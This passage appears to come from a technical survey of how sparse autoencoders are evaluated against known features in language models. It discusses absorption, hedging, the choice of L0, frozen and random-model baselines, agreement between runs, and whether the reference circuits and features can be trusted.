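The toy model exaggerates the incentive because nearly all of its variance is structureless noise. In L10H0's queries, much of the other variation comes from the names. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the split may not be an error, because a two-valued attribute might not belong to the sparsest description of what the model computes. But someone who wants to edit the order of the names would have to find and change ten latents instead of one.

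Restricting the number of latents helped in the toy model. With only two, training approximately recovered the ideal pair for L1 coefficients between 1 and 3. On a real task, nobody knows the right number of latents in advance, and a dictionary small enough to represent the order without splitting it across latents could have too few latents to represent the names.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead, as in the animal and dog example. Chanin and colleagues tested for this in language models with a spelling task. Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with "dog has the first letter:". The right answer is known for every word. The specific and general features form a hierarchy because a word like "short" always starts with S.

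As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at the word itself. They compared each probe with the best latent for that letter in each of DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes' F1. The latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to fire on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

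One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired on that word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent does when it fires, so it added about as much of the S direction.

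Chanin and colleagues then checked that the model relies on this component. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other SAE latent. Once they took the S direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The S information had moved into the "short" latent, and the model was using it there. These results are stronger evidence than a gap in the main latent's firing, which could also come from a badly set threshold.

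To count such cases over many words, they defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how removing each active latent would change the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other letters.
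4. Count an absorption if the latent whose removal does the most damage has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Step 1 keeps the metric from penalizing harmless splits. In one SAE, for example, separate latents fire on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". A user can easily identify both latents and combine them. Absorption leaves exceptions that are much harder to guess, because nothing about the main latent suggests that it will fail to fire on "short".

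Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They regard the absorption rate as an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word has little effect.

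They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models, so it is not limited to Gemma Scope. Changing the width or L0 reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removal experiment with a calculation based on the probe's direction. The calculation works at every layer but, unlike the experiment, doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed component. Papers on newer SAE designs still use the test. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of related concepts. The second paper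 averages only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6, which makes sense because an SAE can't absorb a feature that the model barely represents.

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-supported remedy. Their nested losses penalize gaps in a general latent's firing even if a specific latent covers them. Bussmann and colleagues compared them with ordinary SAEs on a tree of features embedded in 20 dimensions. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing whenever a child fired, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing.

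They also found that latents in larger ordinary SAEs could miss examples that the corresponding latents in smaller ones caught. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words that included "she", "girl" and "Lily". The corresponding latent in a 1,000-latent SAE didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and reconstructed only slightly worse.

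### Hedging

Absorption occurs only when an SAE has enough latents for both the general and the specific feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when there are too few. Ideally, an SAE with only one latent for two features would represent one feature and ignore the other. If the features are correlated, however, it can reduce reconstruction error by mixing them in that latent.

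Suppose again that the features "animal" and "dog" have directions $a$ and $d$ of length 1 at right angles, but that the SAE has only one latent. Animals appear in 25% of inputs, and a fifth of these animals are dogs. If the latent represents "animal" alone, it leaves an error of 1 on every dog, for an average of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If it instead adds $a + 0.2d$ whenever an animal is present, the error on a dog falls to $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the error on other animals rises from 0 to $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The average is then 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.04, which is lower than for the correct latent. Both latents fire on the same inputs, so a limit on active latents does not prevent the mixing.

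The value 0.2 comes from a general rule. For a latent that switches on with the first feature, the best direction is the average activation when it is on minus the average when it is off. The decoder's offset can supply the second average. The share of the second feature is then

$$P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) - P(\text{second} \mid \text{not first})$$

The table applies this formula to the four cases for which Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent.

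| Relation between the features | Second feature's rate with / without the first | Share by the formula | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 | Only the first feature |
| Second occurs only with the first | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 | The second feature at about a quarter of the first's weight |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 | Some of the second feature, unless the L1 penalty was high |
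| Negative correlation | 0.1 / 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of the second feature |

A strong L1 penalty helped only with the positive correlation, where the mixed latent also fires on the second feature alone, which increases the penalty. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases. Correlation therefore interferes with learning the features here only because the SAE has fewer latents than features.

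Comparing both the encoder and the decoder with the known directions distinguishes hedging from absorption. In absorption, the "animal" latent has the right decoder direction, but its encoder subtracts "dog" so that the latent stays off when a dog appears. In hedging, both its encoder and its decoder include some "dog". A wider SAE has more absorption and less hedging.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging without known features by widening a trained SAE. They added 64 latents and trained it further, alongside a copy with no added latents as a control. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

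On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links. This single example fits the explanation, which predicts that such pairs will be related.

Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, because their inner dictionaries are in effect very narrow SAEs. The trade-off can be worthwhile, since Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents still recovered the features best on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two should roughly cancel if the inner dictionaries' losses are weighted correctly. In a toy model with one parent and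 three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE.

On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, while SCR scores were better with higher weights. Chanin's later audit found TPP and SCR unreliable, so the improvement in sparse probing is more convincing. The balancing can't be perfect, because different pairs of features need different weights.

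### The wrong L0

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if it isn't allowed to use enough latents at once. When two features are active but the SAE can use only one latent, mixing a little of the second feature into the first feature's latent lowers the error, as it did for the "animal" latent when "dog" had no latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five features, with two active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from the correct dictionary even though its training started there. The latents for the four features each picked up some of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. Negative mixing could be especially common in language models, since most topics make most other topics less likely.

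In a larger version, the activations contained 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The correct dictionary would therefore look much worse than the wrong one on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixed but many remained correct, so an L0 that is too low seems to do more damage than one that is too high.

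This may explain an odd result from the earlier run of TopK SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where the SAEs matched the planted features better when *k* rose from 20 to 100. The data has 34 active features on average, so 20 was too low and 100 too high.

With known features, an experimenter can simply compare L0 with the true number of active features. For other cases, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the decoder directions $w_i$ of the $L$ latents are to one another:

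$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

If many latents contain pieces of the same correlated features, their directions overlap more and $c_{dec}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

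The evidence for an L0 of 200 as a target is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. On some layers $c_{dec}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the paper that introduced it recommends it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Absorption could also raise $c_{dec}$, since the latents for "dog" and "cat" become more alike if both contain "animal". The best L0 also depends on the test. In the first-letter study, single latents matched the letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

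Even a single SAE may not have one right L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, the latents' projections onto the activations suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at such high L0s.

If the right L0 is uncertain, it is safer to start too high and lower it. In the toy model, SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. Those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of their mixed latents.

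### From symptom to next check

The symptoms can overlap, and one SAE can have several of these problems, so the middle column gives only the likeliest cause.

| Symptom against the known features | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute has latents for most of its values and another for almost none, though the model uses both | Occlusion | Subtract part of the stronger features, retrain, and see whether the missing ones appear |
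| Many latents are precise for the same value but each has low recall, and their subsets have no clear meaning | Over-splitting | Score their union on new prompts, and compare SAEs with fewer latents |
| A general latent has the right direction but skips certain inputs, where a specific latent fires | Absorption | Remove the specific latent, then repeat after taking the general direction out of it |
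| A latent's encoder and decoder both contain part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own | Hedging | Add latents, continue training, and see whether that part moves to a new latent |
| Most latents contain positive or negative parts of correlated features, even though the SAE is wide enough | L0 too low | Retrain with a higher L0, or start high and lower it |
| Many latents are correct, but others are mixed or fire on too many inputs | L0 too high | Retrain with a lower L0, or with a separate threshold for each latent |

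## Which baselines and repeat runs a score needs

A high score against known features is good evidence for an SAE only if something that could not have learned those features scores lower. Trivial methods are the weakest baseline and score about 0.5 on RAVEL. An SAE can beat that score without having found the right features, because tens of thousands of random directions are already useful, and because some properties of a text are easy to read from any network that processes it. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

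### Freezing part of the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE on real activations:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. Training still adjusts the encoder, so the SAE can learn when each latent fires but not which direction it writes.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting directions, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold above which each latent fires.
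- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but if a direction's cosine similarity with its random start falls below 0.8, the training procedure pulls it back to that limit.

The SAEs were trained on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. All versions were trained on the same data in the same order.

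The abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These figures do not all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
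|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and also had the high interpretability score, which came from a single run on 200 latents. The SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but hardly beat the trivial methods at editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

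The frozen decoder in the table also used some information from the data, because its random directions were sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions were sampled uniformly from the whole space, its explained variance fell to 0.43 and its probing accuracy to 0.67.

Over both Gemma layers, the Llama layer and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Saying that the baselines as a group match trained SAEs therefore overstates the result. The claim fits the soft-frozen decoder better, since its editing score was never significantly worse. But each version had only three runs, and their spread gives the difference at layer 12 a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.1. The trained SAE could therefore be better by almost 0.1, which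 is a large part of its lead over the trivial methods.

At the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly have distinguished them from a baseline. The claim that a nearly random decoder edits facts as well as a trained one is therefore supported by only one layer of one model.

### Does a cosine similarity of 0.8 leave room for learning?

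An obvious objection is that the soft-frozen decoder is not very frozen. If $r$ is a latent's random start, the limit allows any direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, including a feature of the model. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has one of about 0.02.

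Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline cannot represent the model's features, because the chance that any latent's limit includes a given feature is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. That rules out a close copy of a feature, but not a similarity of 0.6. They also trained SAEs with tighter limits, which test the objection more directly. The top row below shows the frozen decoder with evenly drawn directions.

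| Lowest similarity allowed with the start | Highest possible similarity with a feature at right angles to the start | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The objection is partly right. The editing score rises from 0.56 to 0.68 once the directions can move a little, so most of the soft-frozen SAE's gain comes from the small learned part, and it is not an example of an SAE that has learned nothing. However, at a limit of 0.95, at least 90% of each direction's squared length still comes from its random start, and the SAE keeps about four fifths of the trained SAE's lead over the trivial methods. A good RAVEL score therefore does not show that the decoder directions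 are close to the model's features.

Probing accuracy barely changes with the limit, which makes sense because probing uses only the latents' activations, and all the SAEs in this table have a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for scores based on firing patterns, such as F1 or coverage.

The soft-frozen SAE may also resemble an ordinary SAE early in training. After 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. A score that levels off this early can't measure how well later training refines the directions.

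### Why the frozen decoder failed on the IOI circuit

On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen decoders were much worse at editing names and their order than ordinary task SAEs. This is consistent with the Gemma-2-2B results, where the fully frozen decoder was also clearly worse at editing. Only the soft-frozen decoder kept up there, and the IOI study did not include one.

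The IOI test may still be the stricter of the two, because it limits how many latents an edit can change, while a RAVEL mask can select any number. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the two that best fit a desired change together reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with it. An equal mix of the best hundred reaches about 0.56. A test that allows only two or four changes therefore penalises a dictionary that works only through large groups of latents.

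Random directions can match a desired change more closely in the IOI circuit, where the queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions. The best of 1,024 random directions there has a similarity of about 0.4 with any desired change, compared with about 0.09 for the best one in the Gemma experiment. The IOI result is more convincing because the frozen decoders failed despite this advantage.

The studies differ in too many other ways to be certain that the limit explains the difference in their results. The IOI study used L1/ReLU SAEs trained on a narrow task in GPT-2 Small, one attention head at a time, and counted matching next-token predictions. The RAVEL experiment used newer designs trained on web text, and its score averaged how often the intended changes occurred with how often unintended ones did not. It would help to test a soft-frozen decoder on the IOI circuit and to run RAVEL with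 a limit on the number of latents in the mask.

### SAEs trained on a random transformer

Freezing an SAE tests whether the SAE's training mattered. To test whether the language model's training mattered, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on models with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three random versions:

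- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with new random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same kind of copy, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter and leave the model

In a fourth version, the model kept its trained weights but received new random noise for every token, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

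In many settings, SAEs on the three random versions had interpretability scores and explained variance similar to those on the trained model. The version with noise scored near chance on interpretability, so the metric can detect a complete lack of structure. The trained and random models differed more at the smallest sizes.

The latents themselves were different. In the random versions of the largest model, typical latents fired on one token, such as "tasks", "small" or "Fest". A latent in layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Latents for single words are easy to describe, so they score well. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

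$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent's token entropy is $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and 2.08 for one that fires equally on eight. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the random models.

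SAEs trained on random models may be finding real features that come from the input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The output is $(WD)z$, so each feature keeps its strength in $z$ but has a new direction. An SAE could recover these features correctly, although the model's training did not create them.

The random-model control is most useful when the model has to compute the known features. On chess, SAEs trained on a random model could hardly reconstruct the board, because a list of moves does not state where every piece is now. Heap and colleagues offer another explanation for why chess differs from language, which is that concepts in language are rare in a way that concepts in a board game need not be.

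For the IOI task, a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights would be a useful control for the F1 scores of name latents, since the names are already in the prompt. It can't serve as a control for sufficiency, editing or loss recovered, because a random model can't do the task.

### Probes and simple edits as an upper reference

Supervised methods show how much better an SAE could have done. Korznikov and colleagues cite two critical comparisons from 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues is a case study in probing. *AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues covers steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

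Supervised methods also clearly beat SAEs on two tests with known features, chess coverage and RAVEL. The reference dictionary in the IOI study is itself a simple steering method that subtracts one average and adds another. In their May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues found that both task SAEs and full-distribution SAEs controlled the model less well than this baseline. Only the later Gated and TopK task SAEs came close to it.

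Scoring below a probe is less damaging for an SAE than scoring below a frozen SAE. A probe needs labels for a property someone has already thought of, while an SAE can suggest properties nobody was looking for. But if a frozen SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, the test gives no reason to think that training the frozen part helped. A fair comparison with a probe has to count the labels both methods use, because choosing the best of 73,728 latents for a property uses labels too.

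### How much two runs agree

Researchers often train an SAE only once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

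Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had high interpretability scores, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

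The shared latents are hard to explain as slightly adjusted random directions. Suppose latents from two runs both move towards the same feature, which is at right angles to both of their starting directions. If each ends with a similarity of $c$ to the feature, and the rest of it still points along its own starting direction, the two latents have a similarity of $c^2$ to each other. The soft-frozen limit keeps $c$ to at most 0.6, so their similarity would be at most 0.36. To reach a similarity of 0.7, each latent needs a $c$ of at least 0.84, which leaves it with a similarity of at most 0.55 to its starting direction. Measuring agreement between runs might therefore separate trained SAEs from soft-frozen ones, which RAVEL did not do.

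Agreement between runs also depends on the settings. It rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a higher *k*. L1/ReLU and Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents shared between small ReLU SAEs. But L1/ReLU SAEs did worst on many of SAEBench's labelled tests and worse than TopK SAEs on the IOI circuit. Ranking designs by agreement would therefore give a very different order from ranking them against known features.

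Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data reproducible latents require. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's rule. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner in both pairings | ReLU, shared |
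|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs' reconstruction scores were often close to the reference after training on 25 million tokens, and their probing scores after only 5 million. An SAE can therefore score close to the reference while most of its latents are still changing. It is less clear that the amount of data is the cause, because the paper describes training every SAE for the same number of steps but also using each activation only once, which would give the runs with less data far fewer steps.

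### Why agreement does not prove correctness

SAEs can agree because they minimise the same loss. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same directions under four conditions: they optimise the same objective, their data represents it accurately, training finds the minimum, and every minimum has the same set of directions. None of these conditions requires the directions to match the language model's own features. If the "animal plus dog" dictionary is the only minimum, well-trained SAEs will all agree on it.

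Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random weights. If their decoders are frozen, their decoder directions are identical before they see any data. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from the seed. A shared start may also explain some of the agreement in the data experiment. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

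Two SAEs can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model represents something in a plane, with all directions in the plane equally common. One SAE covers the plane with three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct every point, and their losses are equal by symmetry. But the closest latents between the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the SAEs share no latents under the 0.7 rule.

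In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents reappearing in other runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had little effect individually, but together they occupied low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs. On synthetic data with features that occupy such subspaces, SAEs found the right subspace but did not consistently learn the same latents across runs.

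Agreement between runs is most useful alongside a test against known features. If a latent matches a known feature in only one of five runs, the match may be luck. A match in all five is repeatable, but the evidence that it is correct still comes from the known feature.

### A minimal reporting checklist

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reading the results metric by metric. On their Gemma-2-2B setup, one SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU. A new SAE and three baselines with three runs each would take about 144 GPU-hours, which is affordable for most groups that propose new designs. For tests against known features, a report should include at least:

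1. **Trivial scores.** Give the score for making no edit and for replacing the whole activation, or the F1 of a latent that is always on.
2. **Frozen baselines.** Show every baseline on every metric, not just the best one for each.
3. **A random model.** Train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, for any score that does not depend on the model's answers.
4. **A supervised method.** Use a probe for detection or average activations for editing, with the same labels and test prompts.
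5. **The size of each edit.** State how many latents it changed and how much of the activation's weight it removed.
6. **Selection.** State which labels and prompts helped to choose the SAE, its settings and its latents, and test on others.
7. **Spread between runs.** Use at least three different random starts, and give the spread of the score as well as its average.
8. **Agreement between latents.** Give the matching rule and the share of latents that pass it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output.

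## When the reference itself may be wrong

Frozen baselines and repeat runs test the SAE, but not whether the known features are correct. If the reference is wrong, the SAE may score low because of the reference's errors, or high only because it shares them.

### The attributes are a human choice

Makelov and colleagues judge an SAE against attributes they impose, which they call a central limitation of their method. They reduce this problem by testing the reference causally and choosing latents flexibly for each edit.

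The experimenter still decides which edits to test. Each counterfactual prompt changes the indirect object, the subject or their order, so latents that are ideal for changing something else don't improve the score. Sufficiency and necessity don't depend on these attributes, but they evaluate only the reconstruction as a whole.

Causal checks also can't always distinguish between two descriptions. In the earlier example, swapping a latent for "Mary and ABB" with one for "John and ABB" gave exactly the same activation as swapping separate latents for the names. Similarly, if a model stored each combination as one unit, a reference dictionary with separate features could still pass every editing test, as long as each combination's activation equaled the sum of its separate features. That reference would then make a correct SAE look bad, because the edit magnitude metric uses the supervised edit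 as the correct size and would count the SAE's swap as overwriting the order.

The parts of the model that read an activation can provide better evidence. For example, S and Pos features interact separately in L10H0, which we would not expect if the head read combined units.

Location also matters, because an SAE can show that it separates attributes only where more than one is present. Successful edits of the order in the S-Inhibition heads, which carry both S and Pos, should therefore count for more than successful edits of the name in the name movers' outputs, which mainly carry the indirect object.

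### The circuit may be incomplete

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the main ones. Suppose head A supplies 2 points of the logit difference, and head B supplies those points only when A is removed. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the difference by 2 points. A search that removes one component at a time would leave both heads out of the circuit.

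Faithfulness scores, which measure how much a circuit explains, also depend on the method. To compute one, the researcher keeps the circuit and replaces the rest of the model's activations. The researcher chooses the replacement values, the tokens at which to make the replacements, and whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the scores are highly sensitive to such choices, including some that look minor, and concluded that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

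The average activations used to replace a head's output can affect whether that head seems necessary to a circuit. Wang and colleagues took their averages from prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a book to". An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the signal that a name has occurred twice, because every such prompt repeats a name. A head that only signals repetition would then look unnecessary, since its average output would do the same job. The finding that the IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference therefore applies to one kind of replacement.

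A circuit's score can even depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 4 and 0.2. Dividing the averages gives 2.1/2.5 = 0.84, but averaging the two ratios gives 0.6. Makelov and colleagues divide the averages to get their sufficiency score. They acknowledge that a few prompts could dominate it, although in their data the logit differences stay close to the mean.

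The account of what the circuit computes may be incomplete too. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the model still ranked the right one higher on 77% of prompts, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a model that could only reject a repeated name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that the model reused all of the circuit's components, with some additional connections, even on prompt variants where the published algorithm should fail. The list of components was therefore more reliable than the description of the algorithm, and SAE tests take their attributes from that description.

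These gaps affect some SAE scores more than others. Edit accuracy compares an edit with the true counterfactual activation at the same locations. If a missed head elsewhere keeps promoting the original name, it does so in both runs, which makes the test less sensitive but doesn't favour either dictionary. Sufficiency is more vulnerable because a missed head can restore the correct answer after a poor reconstruction, which is another reason to compare it with mean ablation. Repeating the edits on cross-sections from several circuit-finding methods would also show whether the ranking of SAEs changes.

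### Canonical units

Even a complete circuit might not settle how finely to divide the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to test whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

SAE stitching inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the inserted latents improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE's dictionary was missing the information they carry. Others were similar to latents the smaller SAE already had and could replace them.

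The second method was to train a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE often broke a latent into several interpretable parts. For example, it broke a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This is a problem for tests that score SAEs against labels. If the label is "mentions Einstein", an SAE with an Einstein latent gets a perfect F1, while one with separate latents for the concept's three parts gets a low score, although both may describe the text equally well. But finding composite latents doesn't show that the model itself lacks indivisible features, since SAEs learn merged latents even on synthetic data with simple planted features.

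Some properties may not correspond to single directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, and years along smooth curves. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly spaced on a circle. Three latents 120° apart can reconstruct all of them, but each latent fires on seven months, so its F1 for any one month is at most 0.25. The SAE would get a low coverage score for months even though it had lost no information about them. A supervised dictionary with one feature per month would get a perfect score and could be used to change January to April. But its list of labels would leave out the circular order, which the model may use to answer questions such as "What is three months after January?"

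### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) defends the idea of one right dictionary. It starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a set of $M$, and the directions overlap little enough that one can work out from the activation which features are present and how strongly.

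They prove in their first theorem that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ features per input, and that any such dictionary with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ for some input. For example, if inputs need up to 20 features, a dictionary with one fewer direction than this one would need at least 40 for some input.

Peng and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. The theorem also requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, with enough variety in their strengths. A strict hierarchy breaks this condition, because "dog" never occurs without "animal".

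The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be that share for the $j$-th most common feature. An SAE with $m$ latents that can use $K$ at a time, and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature for which

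$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature is therefore safe if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE 100 times as wide has only about 10 times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this.

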